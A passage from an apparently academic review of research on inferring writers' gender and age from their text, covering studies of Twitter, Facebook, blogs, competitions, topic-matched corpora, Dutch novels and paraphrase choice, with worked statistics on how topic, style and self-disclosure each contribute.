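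The test may explain the absence of "the". For each word, the researchers compared the percentage of women who had used it at least once with the percentage of men who had. Nearly everyone uses "the" at least once in 640 tweets, so the test could hardly have detected a difference in how often men and women use it. Schwartz and colleagues instead compared rates of use on Facebook, and found that a high rate of articles was a strong sign of a male writer.

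Bamman and colleagues also sorted all 10,000 items into categories by hand. Two of them did this separately and agreed on 90%. Men used about 30% more named entities (names of particular people, companies, products or teams), such as "lebron" and "iphone". Women used about 40% more emoticons and unpronounceable abbreviations. Ordinary dictionary words made up almost the same share of both genders' tweets, 74.2% for women and 74.9% for men.

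It is tempting to read these figures as a contrast between informative men and expressive women. To see whether that held for actual groups of people, the researchers sorted users by vocabulary and ignored gender:

1. The program assigned every user at random to one of 20 clusters.
2. It calculated the typical word use of each cluster.
3. It moved each user to the cluster whose typical word use was closest to their own.
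4. It repeated the second and third steps until the clusters settled.

The result depends on the random start, so they ran the procedure 25 times and kept the version that fitted the data best. They had first removed some men at random to make the numbers of women and men equal. Of the 17 clusters with at least 100 members, 14 were at least 60% female or at least 60% male. The table shows six of them, with rates per 100 words.

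| Typical words | Women | Emoticons and abbreviations | Named entities | Taboo words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hubs, recipe, fabric | 90% | 3.27 | 1.66 | 0.14 |
| hipster, #idol, totes | 63% | 1.84 | 2.02 | 0.52 |
| gop, senate, unions | 28% | 2.09 | 3.10 | 0.23 |
| finna, lls, lmaoo | 26% | 5.95 | 2.01 | 2.32 |
| api, plugin, developers | 15% | 1.51 | 2.03 | 0.34 |
| #nhl, #knicks, qb | 11% | 1.60 | 3.78 | 0.36 |
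| *All women* | | 4.28 | 1.94 | 0.47 |
| *All men* | | 2.99 | 2.51 | 0.69 |

Women use more emoticons than men across the whole sample, but many clusters do not fit this pattern, and several reverse it. The "hipster" cluster is mostly female but uses fewer emoticons and abbreviations than the average man. The "finna" cluster, whose vocabulary includes features of African-American English, is nearly three-quarters male but uses more emoticons and abbreviations than the average woman. Men swear more than women overall, but the mostly male politics, software and sport clusters all swear less than the average woman.

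The clusters also suggest why men use more names. Women in the mostly male clusters devoted to sport, politics, and technology and marketing mention named entities about as often as the rest of their cluster, and much more often than the average man. Bamman and colleagues concluded that the most likely cause was subject matter, since men more often wrote about hobbies and careers that involve a lot of names. On this account, a woman who tweets about ice hockey will look male in her use of names, however she phrases her tweets.

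Even so, the researchers thought that topic and style were as hard to separate in these clusters as in words like "hoops". They drew on the sociolinguist Penelope Eckert, who argues that people choose a way of speaking to present themselves as a certain kind of person, and that being that kind of person also affects what they talk about. For example, "hubs", the top word in the cluster that is 90% female, refers to a husband, which is a topic, but it is also an affectionate short form, which is a matter of style. A woman who uses it also usually reveals that she is married, and counting the word can't separate these three kinds of information.

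Vocabulary also varied with the people users talked to. Among the tenth of women whose language the classifier scored as most female, an average of 77% of regular contacts were women, compared with 40% among the tenth scored as least female. The correlation doesn't show whether people adapt their language to their friends or choose friends who share their interests. Either way, a classifier that appears to detect a user's gender may partly be detecting the gender of the people they talk to.

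### Topics, words and phrases on Facebook

Schwartz and colleagues compared different ways of grouping the same people's words, so theirs is the most useful Facebook study for separating what people write about from how they word it. Almost 75,000 volunteers, who had taken personality tests through a Facebook application, let the researchers analyse their status updates. Each had written at least 1,000 words, and the average was 4,129. The researchers trained classifiers on three-quarters of the volunteers and tested them on the rest, using three sets of features.

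The first set came from LIWC, the program that counts words in fixed categories. The study used a version with 64 categories, covering grammar, such as articles and prepositions, and subjects, such as family and work. The second set consisted of 2,000 "topics" that a program had found by itself. The third consisted of single words, and of two- and three-word phrases whose words occurred together much more often than chance would predict.

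The program found the topics with a method called latent Dirichlet allocation. It treats each message as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities attached. It begins by assigning every word in every message to a topic at random. It then goes through the words again and again and reassigns each one, favouring topics that are already common in the same message and topics that already contain the same word. Words that tend to occur in the same messages, such as "Tuesday" and "Friday", gradually end up together. The program knows nothing about the writers. The researchers then measured how much each user drew on each topic with the formula

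p(topic | user) = Σ p(topic | word) × p(word | user)

where the sum runs over all words. If a user makes up 1% of their text with a word that belongs to a topic half the time, that word adds 0.5 percentage points to the user's score for the topic.

| Features | Gender, accuracy | Age, correlation with true age | Share of age variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC categories | 78.4% | 0.65 | 42% |
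| Topics | 87.5% | 0.80 | 64% |
| Words and phrases | 91.4% | 0.83 | 69% |
| Words, phrases and topics | 91.9% | 0.84 | 71% |
| All three | 91.9% | 0.84 | 71% |

The last column shows the squared correlation. Always guessing "female" would be right about 62% of the time, because that was the share of women among the volunteers. Over that baseline, the topics alone achieve about 85% of the best model's gain in accuracy for gender. For age, they explain about 90% as much variation as the best model. LIWC's categories did not improve the classifier once it had the individual words.

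A "topic" here is a group of words that tend to occur together, whatever the reason, so these results don't necessarily show that subject matter accounts for most of the gender difference. People who write "soooo", for example, also tend to write "yay". *Women are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men* (Park, Yaden and colleagues, 2016) listed the most gendered topics for a largely overlapping group of Facebook users. The topic most typical of women contained "excited", "tomorrow", "soooo", "super" and "yay". Six of the top 20 for women consisted largely of emoticons, endearments, laughter and stretched spellings. The men's list was closer to topics in the ordinary sense, with government, football, video games, guns and guitars, although swearing came fourth.

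So the 87.5% reflects a good deal of manner as well as subject matter. If two near-synonyms, such as "yummy" and "tasty", fall into the same topic, replacing one with the other hardly changes a user's topic scores. These scores therefore leave out much of the difference between similar expressions, yet they come within four points of the full vocabulary. A person who replaced words with synonyms of the same tone, and kept writing about the same things with the same enthusiasm, would probably leave most of the signal in place.

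The differences between women and men on any one topic were small. Park and colleagues measured them with Cohen's *d*, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. The average across 1,281 topics was 0.12. If equal numbers of women and men follow normal distributions with the same spread, a single topic with that *d* identifies gender with an accuracy of Φ(0.06), or about 52%. Even the "excited, soooo" topic, with the largest *d* of 0.63, would manage only 62%. But small differences add up. With *n* unrelated topics, the combined *d* is the individual *d* multiplied by √*n*, and

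0.12 × √1,281 ≈ 4.3, for an accuracy of Φ(2.15) ≈ 98%

Actual accuracy is lower because the topics overlap: someone who writes about football often writes about winning too. The calculation still shows why removing a few giveaway words does little to reduce the accuracy of a classifier that uses hundreds.

Many of the strongest cues to age were words about the writer's stage of life. "School" and "homework" marked users aged 13 to 18, "semester" and "college" those aged 19 to 22, and "at work" and "new job" those aged 23 to 29. Words such as "son" and "daughter" became steadily more common with age. Words about drinking also changed, from "drunk" and "hangover" among the college-age users to "beer" and "ale" in the next group. Slang and emoticons marked the youngest users as well, but a teenager who stopped using them would still be easy to identify from complaints about homework. This agrees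 with the blog studies, in which content words predicted age better than style did.

The phrases "my wife" and "my girlfriend" were strong signs that a writer was a man, but the strongest such signs of a woman were the single words "husband" and "boyfriend". Schwartz and colleagues looked at the words that came before these nouns and found that men used "my" more often, while women used a wider range, including "her" and "amazing". They suggested that this is partly because men talk less about other people's partners. "Husband" is therefore a sign of a woman partly because women mention their own husbands and partly because they discuss other people's.

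### How much text a profiler needs

These accuracies depend on having a lot of text from each person. Sap, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Developing Age and Gender Predictive Lexica over Social Media*, built a simpler model for Facebook, a weighted list of single words. It matched the earlier 91.9% for gender, and adding phrases raised this only to 92.7%. They then gave the model fewer messages from each user. The word counts below are estimates based on 20 words per message, the average Schwartz and colleagues reported.

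| Messages per user | Words | Gender, accuracy | Age, correlation with true age |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (about 205) | 4,100 | 91.9% | 0.83 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 90.1% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 400 | 79.6% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 100 | 63.5% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 20 | 55.4% | 0.16 |

Halving the text from 200 messages to 100 made little difference to accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly below 100 messages because the classifier relies on rare words. A word that someone uses once in 1,000 words has an 86% chance of appearing in 100 of their messages, a 33% chance of appearing in 20, and a 2% chance of appearing in one. A single message therefore contains almost none of the words the classifier uses.

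With only one message, the model scored below the 61.7% it would have got by always guessing "female", because the researchers had fitted its weights to people's long-run habits. In a 20-word message, a single word makes up 5% of the text, so its weight has far too much effect. Burger and colleagues trained a separate classifier on individual tweets and got 67.8%, 13 points above their baseline. Someone who posts once under a throwaway name is much safer than someone with a long history, but a profiler built for short texts can still do better than chance.

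The error in predicting age also depends on the ages of the users tested. On randomly chosen Facebook users, most of them young, Sap and colleagues' model was off by 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for always guessing the mean age. On a sample with nearly equal numbers in every age band from 13 to 60, the average error doubled to 6.9 years, compared with 11.6 for guessing the mean.

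### Simple n-grams in the PAN competitions

These studies are hard to compare because each used different people and different amounts of text. PAN, a series of authorship analysis competitions, avoids this problem by giving every team the same training texts and testing their programs on the same unseen ones. In 2017, teams had to identify the gender of Twitter users and the national variety of their language in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. The winner was one of the simplest of the 22 entries ranked in PAN's *Author Profiling 2017* (2017).

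Basile, Dwyer and colleagues (2017), in *N-GrAM*, describe this system, which they built at the University of Groningen. It counts strings of three to five characters, single words and pairs of words, and gives each item the weight

(1 + log *c*) × idf

where *c* is the number of times it appears in one user's tweets, and idf is a factor that is larger for items that fewer users share. The logarithm keeps a word that someone repeats 50 times from counting 50 times as much. A support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the widest gap between two classes, then learns how to combine the items. The system identified gender with 82.5% accuracy on average across the four languages and 82.3% in English, where the baseline was 50%.

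The Groningen team had tried to improve on this with more sophisticated features, but nearly all of them failed. Adding parts of speech to single words lowered English accuracy from 82.6% to 81.8%. Emoji lists, place names and Twitter handles didn't help either. The researchers suspected that the n-grams already contained the information in the place names and handles. A classifier that uses all the words also has most of the grammatical information, since those words include articles and pronouns.

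Rarer words seem to have mattered a lot. The organisers' simple comparison program, which used only the 1,000 most frequent words, reached 70.8% in English, more than 11 points below the Groningen system. Those 1,000 words include nearly all the function words and many expressive ones. Basile and colleagues found that the words separating the genders included "league" and "chelsea" for men, and "kitten", "chocolate", "mom" and "sister" for women, along with several emojis.

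They also trained classifiers on different parts of the English text. Words starting with a capital letter, which include names but also "I" and the first word of many sentences, gave 80.2%. Words starting with a small letter gave 77.6%, and the full text gave 81.6%. Either part alone did nearly as well as the full text, just as style and content each had in the blogs.

Some of the useful words were tied to current events, such as "cruz", probably the US politician Ted Cruz, and "imacelebrityau", the hashtag of an Australian television show. The team suspected that such cues wouldn't carry over to other data, and a test across two years of the competition supported this. A classifier trained on English tweets from the 2016 competition scored 75.4% on those from 2017, and one trained on 2017 scored 70% on 2016. Classifiers trained and tested on the same year scored about 82%.

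Simple n-grams remained competitive the following year, when teams could also use images users posted. According to PAN's *Multimodal Gender Identification in Twitter* (2018), n-gram systems won for Spanish and Arabic, the Arabic one with some help from images. A neural network that used both text and images won for English, with 85.8% accuracy.

### What the accuracy figures leave open

We can't tell from these results how far the classifiers relied on topic, manner or disclosure, since differences in topic alone or in manner alone could produce 90% accuracy. Lists of top features are a clue, but they depend on the method that produced them. Burger and colleagues ranked features by how informative they were and found exclamation marks and laughter, while the Groningen team looked for words with very unequal use and found words for football clubs and kittens. To separate the causes, researchers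 have to hold one of them constant, for example by comparing women and men who write about the same subject.

How researchers find their users can also affect the result. Rao and colleagues, for example, found users through links to fraternities and sororities. Fraternity members are mostly young male students with active social lives, so a classifier trained on them may learn the vocabulary of that group rather than of men in general.

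The later studies used broader methods but still left people out. Burger and colleagues could include only Twitter users who also kept a blog, and nearly a quarter of those had not stated a gender. Bamman and colleagues required a common first name and between four and 100 regular contacts, which excluded loners, celebrities and people with unusual names. The Facebook volunteers had an average age of 23 and had all chosen to take a personality test. People who conceal their gender or age are the most likely to be missing from all these samples, but a profiler would be asked about them most often.

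## Studies that hold topic, genre or meaning constant

Men may use a word more often than women because they write more about the subject it belongs to, or because they use it more when writing about the same subject. This formula separates the two:

P(w | g) = Σ P(t | g) × P(w | t, g)

The sum runs over all topics. P(w | g) is the rate at which writers of gender g use the word w. P(t | g) is the share of their writing that deals with topic t, and P(w | t, g) is the rate at which they use the word within that topic. A difference between men and women in P(t | g) is a difference in topic choice, while a difference in P(w | t, g) is a difference in usage.

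### Splitting a word's gender gap

In this invented case, sport fills 40% of men's posts and 20% of women's, and all posts are equally long. Everyone uses "team" 50 times per 10,000 words in posts about sport and 5 times in other posts. The overall rates are

men: 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 5 = 23

women: 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 5 = 14

A classifier would learn that "team" indicates a male writer, although men and women write about sport in exactly the same way. The whole gap of 9 comes from topic choice.

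Now suppose that women use "team" only 45 times per 10,000 words when they write about sport. Their overall rate falls to 13, and the gap grows to 10. To divide the gap, we multiply the difference in each topic's share by the average of the two rates, and the difference in each rate by the average of the two shares:

topic choice: (0.4 − 0.2) × 47.5 + (0.6 − 0.8) × 5 = 8.5

usage: 0.3 × (50 − 45) + 0.7 × (5 − 5) = 1.5

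The result depends on how narrowly we define the topics. Suppose everyone uses "team" 65 times per 10,000 words when writing about football and 5 times when writing about running, and that three-quarters of men's sport posts and two-thirds of women's are about football. The rates for sport as a whole are still 50 for men and 45 for women, but the remaining difference of 1.5 also comes from topic choice. If a study matches men and women only on broad topics, this kind of difference can look like a difference in style.

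Researchers can remove the effect of topic choice by collecting equal numbers of texts by men and women on each topic, which makes P(t | g) the same for both. Writers can still disclose their gender, however. If a woman and a man both write about their marriages, she will usually mention "my husband" and he "my wife".

### Diary entries and filter entries

The blog studies found that women used more personal pronouns and men used more articles. This difference could come partly from the kinds of blog they kept. The linguist Susan Herring and her colleagues had earlier found that more women than men kept personal journals, while men wrote almost all the "filter" blogs, which comment on outside events.

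Herring and Paolillo (2006), in *Gender and genre variation in weblogs*, collected 127 entries from 44 blogs to separate gender from genre. Women wrote about half of the diary entries and about half of the filter entries. The researchers classified each entry rather than each blog because many bloggers wrote both kinds. They used logistic regression to estimate how gender and genre affected the use of 12 features. They expected women to use six of these more, all groups of pronouns, and men to use the other six more, including articles and numbers. They took the features from work by Koppel, Argamon and their colleagues, although that work had found that men used "he" more.

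Gender had no significant overall effect on either set of features. Diary entries contained more of the "female" words, and filter entries more of the "male" ones, though the second difference was borderline (p = 0.051). Bloggers used "I" and related words far more in diary entries than in filter entries, but within each genre women and men used them at almost the same rate. One man's diary entry on his lack of sleep had about 9% "female" words and 6% "male" words, while a woman's filter entry on the Iraq war had about 3% "female" words and 10% "male" words.

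Five of the 12 features did differ significantly by gender, but two of those differences were in the wrong direction.

| Feature | Expected to be more common among | Actually more common among |
|---|---|---|
| "we" and related words | Women | Women |
| "he" and related words | Women | Women |
| "you" and related words | Women | Men |
| Numbers | Men | Men |
| Quantifiers, such as "some" | Men | Women |

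Herring and Paolillo also tested the Gender Genie, a website that predicted a writer's gender with a version of Koppel and colleagues' algorithm. On 66 of the entries, it was right about gender 45.5% of the time, no better than chance. When they counted "female" as a prediction of a diary entry and "male" as a prediction of a filter entry, it was right 61% of the time.

These results fit an experiment by Anna Janssen and Tamar Murachver, which Herring and Paolillo describe. Students wrote passages about either emotional matters or a political debate, and the topic influenced their language most. They used more supposedly female features in the emotional passages and more supposedly male ones in the political passages.

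But 44 bloggers are too few to rule out a real gender difference. If women's and men's averages for a feature differed by 0.3 standard deviations, a comparison of 22 women with 22 men would find a significant difference only about one time in six. The women who wrote filter entries may also have been unusual, because the random sample included so few of them that the researchers added 20 blogs they had found by following links.

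Pronouns can help a profiler that doesn't know the genre, even if women and men write identical diaries. If more women than men write diaries, a high rate of "I" is evidence that the writer is a woman. Herring and Paolillo similarly pointed out that women's and men's language will often differ in practice because they favour different kinds of blog.

### Blog posts matched by topic

In *Gender Attribution*, Sarawgi, Gajulapalli and Choi (2011) controlled topics more closely. They collected 280 blog posts on seven topics: education, travel, spirituality, entertainment, book reviews, history and politics. Each topic had 20 posts by women and 20 by men. They also tried to match narrower subjects, so if a woman had written about the television show *How I Met Your Mother*, they looked for a man who had written about it too. They kept only about the first 450 words of each post.

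They compared several types of classifier. One used character-level language models, which predict each character from those just before it. The researchers trained one model on women's posts and another on men's, and the classifier chose the gender whose model gave a new post the higher probability. When each prediction depends on the two previous characters, the score is

s = Σ log [P(cᵢ | cᵢ₋₂, cᵢ₋₁, women) / P(cᵢ | cᵢ₋₂, cᵢ₋₁, men)]

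where cᵢ is the i-th character, and a positive score means "female". Word-level models work in the same way with words in place of characters.

A third type of classifier used grammar. A program divided each sentence in the training posts into phrases, and the researchers used the results to build one probabilistic grammar for women and one for men. Each grammar contains the probabilities of rules such as "a noun phrase consists of an article and a noun". It also contains the probability of each word given its part of speech, so this method still uses vocabulary. The last type was a maximum entropy classifier (logistic regression), which used single words and ignored their order.

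The researchers ran two experiments on the blogs. In one, every topic appeared in both the training and test posts. In the other, a cross-topic test, they trained on six topics and tested on the seventh. The baseline was 50% in both, and the table gives the best result for each type of classifier.

| Classifier | Topics included in training | Unseen topic |
|---|---|---|
| Character models | 71.3% | 68.3% |
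| Word models | 66.1% | 61.5% |
| Grammar | 64.1% | 59.0% |
| Word-count classifier | 65.8% | 55.9% |

With topics matched, the character models were still 21 percentage points more accurate than chance, and their accuracy fell by only three points on new topics. The word-count classifier's accuracy fell by nearly ten points, which suggests that many of the words it relied on were useful only for certain topics.

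With 280 posts, sampling error alone gives a score of about 71% a margin of roughly five points either way, so the three-point drop for the character models is too small to interpret. The comparison between characters and words is also uncertain because the models had so little training data. In the first experiment, each classifier learned from about 224 posts, or 100,000 words. On Facebook, Schwartz and colleagues found hardly any words with a significant gender difference in a sample of 500 users, but thousands in larger samples. The word models might have done much better with more posts.

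Sarawgi and colleagues describe the character models as learning morphology, the way words are built from parts. But short character sequences also include punctuation, short words and pieces of content words, so the high score doesn't show that morphology was responsible.

The average also hides large differences between topics. After training on the other six topics, the three-character model labelled every political post as a man's, including all 20 by women. It labelled all the women's travel posts correctly, but attributed 15 of the men's 20 to women. The training data were balanced, so the model couldn't have learned that men write more about politics. More likely, political posts contain many of the features that men used more often in the other topics. Classifiers trained on novels have the same problem with non-fiction. The model's scores may still have separated some of the women's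 political posts from the men's, but the cutoff was wrong for that topic.

### Scientific papers by ten authors

Sarawgi and colleagues also used 200 scientific papers, 20 each from five women and five men in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. They kept the first 450 words of each paper. For papers with both male and female co-authors, they used the gender of the senior researcher advising the work.

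They ran three experiments on the papers. In the easiest, they trained on 80% of each author's papers and tested on the rest. In a harder one, they trained on eight authors and tested on the other two, who worked mainly on different research topics. In the hardest, they trained on the blog posts and tested on the papers, changing the topic, genre and authors at once.

| Classifier | Same authors | New authors and subfields | Trained on blogs |
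|---|---|---|---|
| Character models | 91.5% | 76.0% | 58.5% |
| Word models | 87.0% | 63.5% | 51.0% |
| Grammar | 85.0% | 76.0% | 47.5% |
| Word-count classifier | 88.5% | 70.5% | 61.5% |

The results in the "same authors" column are poor evidence about gender. Each author specialised in a different subfield, so a classifier could recognise a subfield, or an author's favourite phrases, and give the label paired with them in training. The researchers called this test a loose upper bound.

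Without this help, the word models' accuracy fell from 85–87% to about 63%. Sarawgi and colleagues concluded that the models had learned topic words. But the models may also have learned personal habits, because the authors changed along with the subfields. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed to test the models on new authors in the same subfields, or on the same authors in new subfields.

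The grammar classifier kept more of its accuracy, and the researchers suggested that formal scientific prose suppresses gendered words such as "lovely", so more of the evidence of gender lies in sentence structure. But the number of authors matters more here than the number of papers. The grammar classifier was right about more than half the papers by nine of the ten authors, and the single-word model about more than half by five. For one woman, the grammar classifier was right 25% of the time and the single-word model 80%. Nine successes in ten would be unlikely by chance, but one or two unusual authors could change the comparison.

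After training on blogs, three of the eight models scored 50% or less on the papers, and another three scored between 51% and 53%. Sarawgi and colleagues saw the best result, 61.5%, as evidence of a gender signal that crosses topics and genres. That evidence is weak, because the score is the highest of eight on papers by ten authors. The best character model identified 99% of the men's papers but 18% of the women's, so it labelled most of the women's papers as male too. The Gender Genie made a similar mistake, identifying 85% of the men's papers and 9% of the women's.

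### Giving everyone the same writing task

Researchers can also control the topic by assigning it. For *Too good to be true?* (van der Vegt, Kleinberg and Gill, 2020), 789 adults in the United Kingdom each wrote two texts averaging about 120 words. In one they described their current thoughts and feelings. For the other, they ranked eight politicians and then insulted the one they liked least.

The second task controls the topic better, because people writing about their thoughts can choose any topic. If topic choice caused most of the gender differences, those differences should be smaller in the insults, but most were larger. In the table, a positive Cohen's *d* means that women used the category more.

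| Category | Thoughts and feelings | Insults |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Pronouns | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| First-person singular pronouns | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Articles | Not significant | −0.31 |

The differences in pronouns and articles therefore appeared even when everyone did the same task, and this study had far more writers than Herring and Paolillo's small blog study. Some differences in content could remain, because women and men may have chosen different politicians or attacked them for different things. Still, the blog study is not enough to show that genre explains all the differences in grammar.

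These differences were too small to predict gender well from such short texts. The best classifiers, both using parts of speech, were right 64% of the time on the thoughts and 70% on the insults. Always guessing "male" would have been right 64% of the time. The six-point gain on the insults is about nine of the 158 people in the test set, which van der Vegt and colleagues considered practically no improvement.

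Short texts could explain much of why van der Vegt and colleagues' scores were low. Sap and colleagues' model was right 63.5% of the time, less than two points above its baseline, when it had about 100 words from each Facebook user, even though the users had chosen their own topics. The low scores therefore don't show that fixing the topic removed most of the signal.

The results for age were also poor. The best models were off by 9.1 years on the thoughts and 10.0 on the insults. The writers' ages had a standard deviation of 12.7 years, so if they followed a normal distribution, always guessing the average age would have been off by about 10.2 years. None of the 89 LIWC categories was significantly related to age in either task.

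### Bestsellers and prize-nominated novels

Novels are much longer than these texts, but novelists choose their own subjects and genres. Koolen and van Cranenburgh (2017), in *These are not the Stereotypes You are Looking For*, compared two collections of Dutch-language novels. The first contained 401 bestsellers and popular library books, including many translations. Women and men had written almost equal numbers of the books, so the collection looked balanced.

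The researchers used a Dutch version of LIWC and found significant gender differences in 48 of 66 categories. Women used more pronouns (*d* = 1.22) and emotion words (1.12), while men used more articles (−1.08) and numbers (−0.86). Many of these differences matched common stereotypes, and they remained when the researchers looked only at general fiction and suspense.

Those two genres still mixed different kinds of book. In general fiction, men had written more of the original Dutch novels and women more of the translated ones, so a translator's habits could look like signs of a female author. The suspense novels included what Dutch publishers market as "literary thrillers", a type whose formula includes a female author. A classifier can predict the author's gender by recognising this type of book, without detecting anything that women's writing has in common more generally.

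The second collection contained 50 novels, all originally in Dutch, nominated for two major literary prizes. Women wrote about half of them. The gender difference in words about occupations, which was −0.75 among the bestsellers, was below 0.1 in size among these novels. Most other differences shrank only mildly, and five grew, including those for negations and positive emotions. None of the differences in this collection was statistically significant, as one might expect with only 50 books.

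The researchers then trained a classifier on the bestsellers, using the frequencies of the more common words. It identified the writer's gender with 82.9% accuracy on bestsellers not used in training and 72% on the prize nominees.

| Novels tested | Women identified correctly | Men identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Bestsellers | 170 of 196 | 151 of 191 |
| Prize nominees | 12 of 24 | 24 of 26 |

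The F1 score of a classifier that used three-character strings fell by a similar amount, from 80.4 to 66.4. F1 combines the share of books by each gender that a classifier finds with how often its labels are right.

In nearly all the additional errors, the word classifier labelled a woman as a man. This is consistent with the classifier having partly learned to tell popular fiction from literary fiction. Among the bestsellers, the general fiction originally written in Dutch was mostly by men, so a woman's literary novel may have resembled it. But part of the 11-point drop could be chance, since the second test had only 50 novels. The change of collection may also have lowered the score, because the classifier had trained only on bestsellers.

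The prize-nominated novels weren't matched by subject, either. Koolen and van Cranenburgh compared the books' subjects using a topic model, like the one in the Facebook study. Military words were more common in the men's novels, and words about settling down, such as "house" and "child", were more common in the women's. The 72% accuracy may therefore partly reflect the writers' choice of topic.

Analysing grammar instead of words doesn't necessarily remove the effect of topic either. Koolen and van Cranenburgh criticise an earlier study of online reviews that treated measurement phrases as a grammatical sign of a male writer. Men and women had reviewed different products, and people need measurements more often when reviewing cars than when reviewing makeup.

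### Choosing between paraphrases

The strictest control is to compare expressions with the same meaning. For example, women and men who both praise a film may choose different adjectives. Preoţiuc-Pietro, Xu and Ungar compared such choices by gender, age and occupational class in *Discovering User Attribute Stylistic Differences via Paraphrasing* (2016). In their released data, *Paraphrase choice based on user traits* (2015), the age groups are under 25 and over 30, and the occupational classes are lower and higher.

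The pairs come from the Paraphrase Database, whose creators used translations to find expressions with similar meanings. If translators render the same French word sometimes as "tasty" and sometimes as "delicious", the two English words are probably paraphrases. In a follow-up study of personality, Preoţiuc-Pietro, Carpenter and Ungar (2017), in *Personality Driven Differences in Paraphrase Preference*, describe the procedure in detail. The database gives each pair an estimated score for equivalence, and they kept the 6.2 million pairs that scored at least 0.2. They then measured how often each group used each expression. Applied to gender, the formula is

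score(w) = log(women's average rate of w / men's average rate of w)

The difference between the two scores in a pair shows which expression women favour relative to men. The rates in this invented example are per 10,000 words.

| Word | Women | Men | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 3.0 | 2.0 | +0.41 |
| superb | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.69 |

The difference is 1.10. If women began praising things twice as often but kept the same mix of words, their rates for both words would double and the scores would become +1.10 and 0, but the difference would still be 1.10. Subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of how often each group expresses the idea.

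A single word choice usually reveals little about the writer's gender. At these rates, women choose "wonderful" over "superb" 94% of the time and men 83% of the time. If women and men make this choice equally often, one "wonderful" raises the probability that the writer is a woman from 50% to only 53%. One "superb" raises the probability that the writer is a man to 73%, but few people use it. In the 2006 blogs, one "husband" would put the probability that the writer is a woman at 83%.

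Xu (2017) reports in *From Shakespeare to Twitter* that women more often used "wonderful" and men "superb", but calls such differences much more subtle than topical ones such as the use of "husband". Xu's slides list one group of paraphrases from the most female choice to the most male: "wonderfully", "delightfully", "beautifully", "fine", "well", "good", "nicely" and "superbly".

These words don't all mean the same thing, and some have several meanings. "Well" can describe someone's health, and "fine" can be a penalty. If men write more often about parking tickets, "fine" will look more masculine even if men don't prefer it as praise. The subtraction removes topic completely only when both expressions have the same meaning and no other uses.

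### How well paraphrase words predict

Preoţiuc-Pietro, Xu and Ungar report that paraphrase choices helped to predict gender, age and occupational class. The 2017 study compared paraphrase words directly with other words, but only for personality. The researchers used Facebook posts from users who scored in the top or bottom fifth on each personality trait. They divided 117,000 common words and phrases into those in at least one paraphrase pair and those in none, and trained a classifier on each set.

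| Trait | Paraphrase words | Other words | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 60.3% | 57.3% | 62.3% |
| Conscientiousness | 55.1% | 58.9% | 63.9% |
| Extraversion | 51.9% | 57.8% | 59.7% |
| Agreeableness | 55.1% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Neuroticism | 54.9% | 59.0% | 63.1% |

Using all words raises accuracy above the 50% baseline. On average, the paraphrase words provide 47% of that gain, and the other words provide 66%. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2017) note that their accuracies were lower than those for demographic attributes in the 2016 study, so these percentages can't simply be applied to gender or age.

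They also don't measure paraphrase choice by itself. The classifier counted how often someone used "tasty", not how often they chose it over "delicious". Someone who writes a lot about food will use both words more, so the counts of words in the database still partly reflect topic, and the classifier can use that.

Some of the paraphrase pairs in *Inducing Lexical Style Properties for Paraphrase and Genre Differentiation* (Pavlick and Nenkova, 2015) are loose, such as "father" and "my dad", "music" and "the band", and "physicians" and "a doctor". Someone who writes "my dad" may be talking about their own family, while "father" could refer to anyone's. Some of the paraphrase words' accuracy could therefore come from topic or self-disclosure.

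Pavlick and Nenkova used a stricter measure in their own study of formality rather than gender. For each text, they counted how often the writer chose a more formal expression when a more casual paraphrase was available. They compared this with a measure that used all words, including topical ones such as "birthday" and "united nations", and checked both against people's ratings.

| Text | Correlation using all words | Correlation using paraphrase choices |
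|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Genres, 20 sentences each | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Removing topic greatly weakened the measure for single sentences, because most of them offer few useful choices. Across 20 sentences, the choices added up, and much more of the relationship remained. Gendered choices may also need a lot of text to show. Xu suggests that a randomly chosen sentence may have no feminine or masculine version.

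### How much of the signal remains

The studies in the table below compare an easier test with a harder one, so we can calculate how much of the gain over the baseline remained on the harder test.

| Change in the test | Classifier | Gain before | Gain after | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From known to unseen blog topics | Character models | 21.3 points | 18.3 points | 86% |
| | Word models | 16.1 | 11.5 | 71% |
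| | Grammar | 14.1 | 9.0 | 64% |
| | Word-count classifier | 15.8 | 5.9 | 37% |
| From known to new authors and subfields | Character models | 41.5 | 26.0 | 63% |
| | Word models | 37.0 | 13.5 | 36% |
| | Grammar | 35.0 | 26.0 | 74% |
| | Word-count classifier | 38.5 | 20.5 | 53% |
| From bestsellers to prize nominees | Common words | 32.3 | 20.0 | 62% |

Vocabulary remained useful in every case, but the word-based classifiers kept only between about a third and 71% of their gain. These figures don't measure how much of the gender signal comes from style, because the blog posts were matched on topic even in the easier test, the tests on papers used different authors as well as different subfields, and the tests on novels used different collections. A direct measurement would compare a random sample of texts from one large group of writers with a topic-matched sample of the same size and length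 from the same group.

Besides the choice between near-synonyms, texts matched on topic can still differ in grammar, expressive words, narrower subject matter and statements about the writer's own life. Paraphrase scores remove more of these other differences than topic matching does, but the 2017 accuracy test brought some of them back by counting how often people used each word.

There is much less evidence about age. The studies of blog genre, matched posts and Dutch novels measured only gender. The 2016 paraphrase study found age differences in word choice, but it compared people under 25 with people over 30 and left out those in between. Many of the strongest age cues on Facebook, such as "homework" and "semester", reflect a stage of life and have few substitutes that would hide it. To compare teenagers and adults on the same topic, researchers would need both groups to write about something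 like a film or a holiday. The assigned-topic study by van der Vegt and colleagues came closest, but it included only adults, and each text was only about 120 words long.

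## Tests on other corpora and languages, with and without words

Researchers use cross-corpus tests to check whether a classifier has learned something general about how women or teenagers write. They train it on one collection of texts and test it on another, where it should fail if it has learned only which subjects and fashions were common in the first. *Overview of the EVALITA 2018 Cross-Genre Gender Prediction (GxG) Task*, a report on an Italian competition, argued that stable results across very different genres would suggest a classifier had found "deeper gender-specific traits rather than dataset characteristics".

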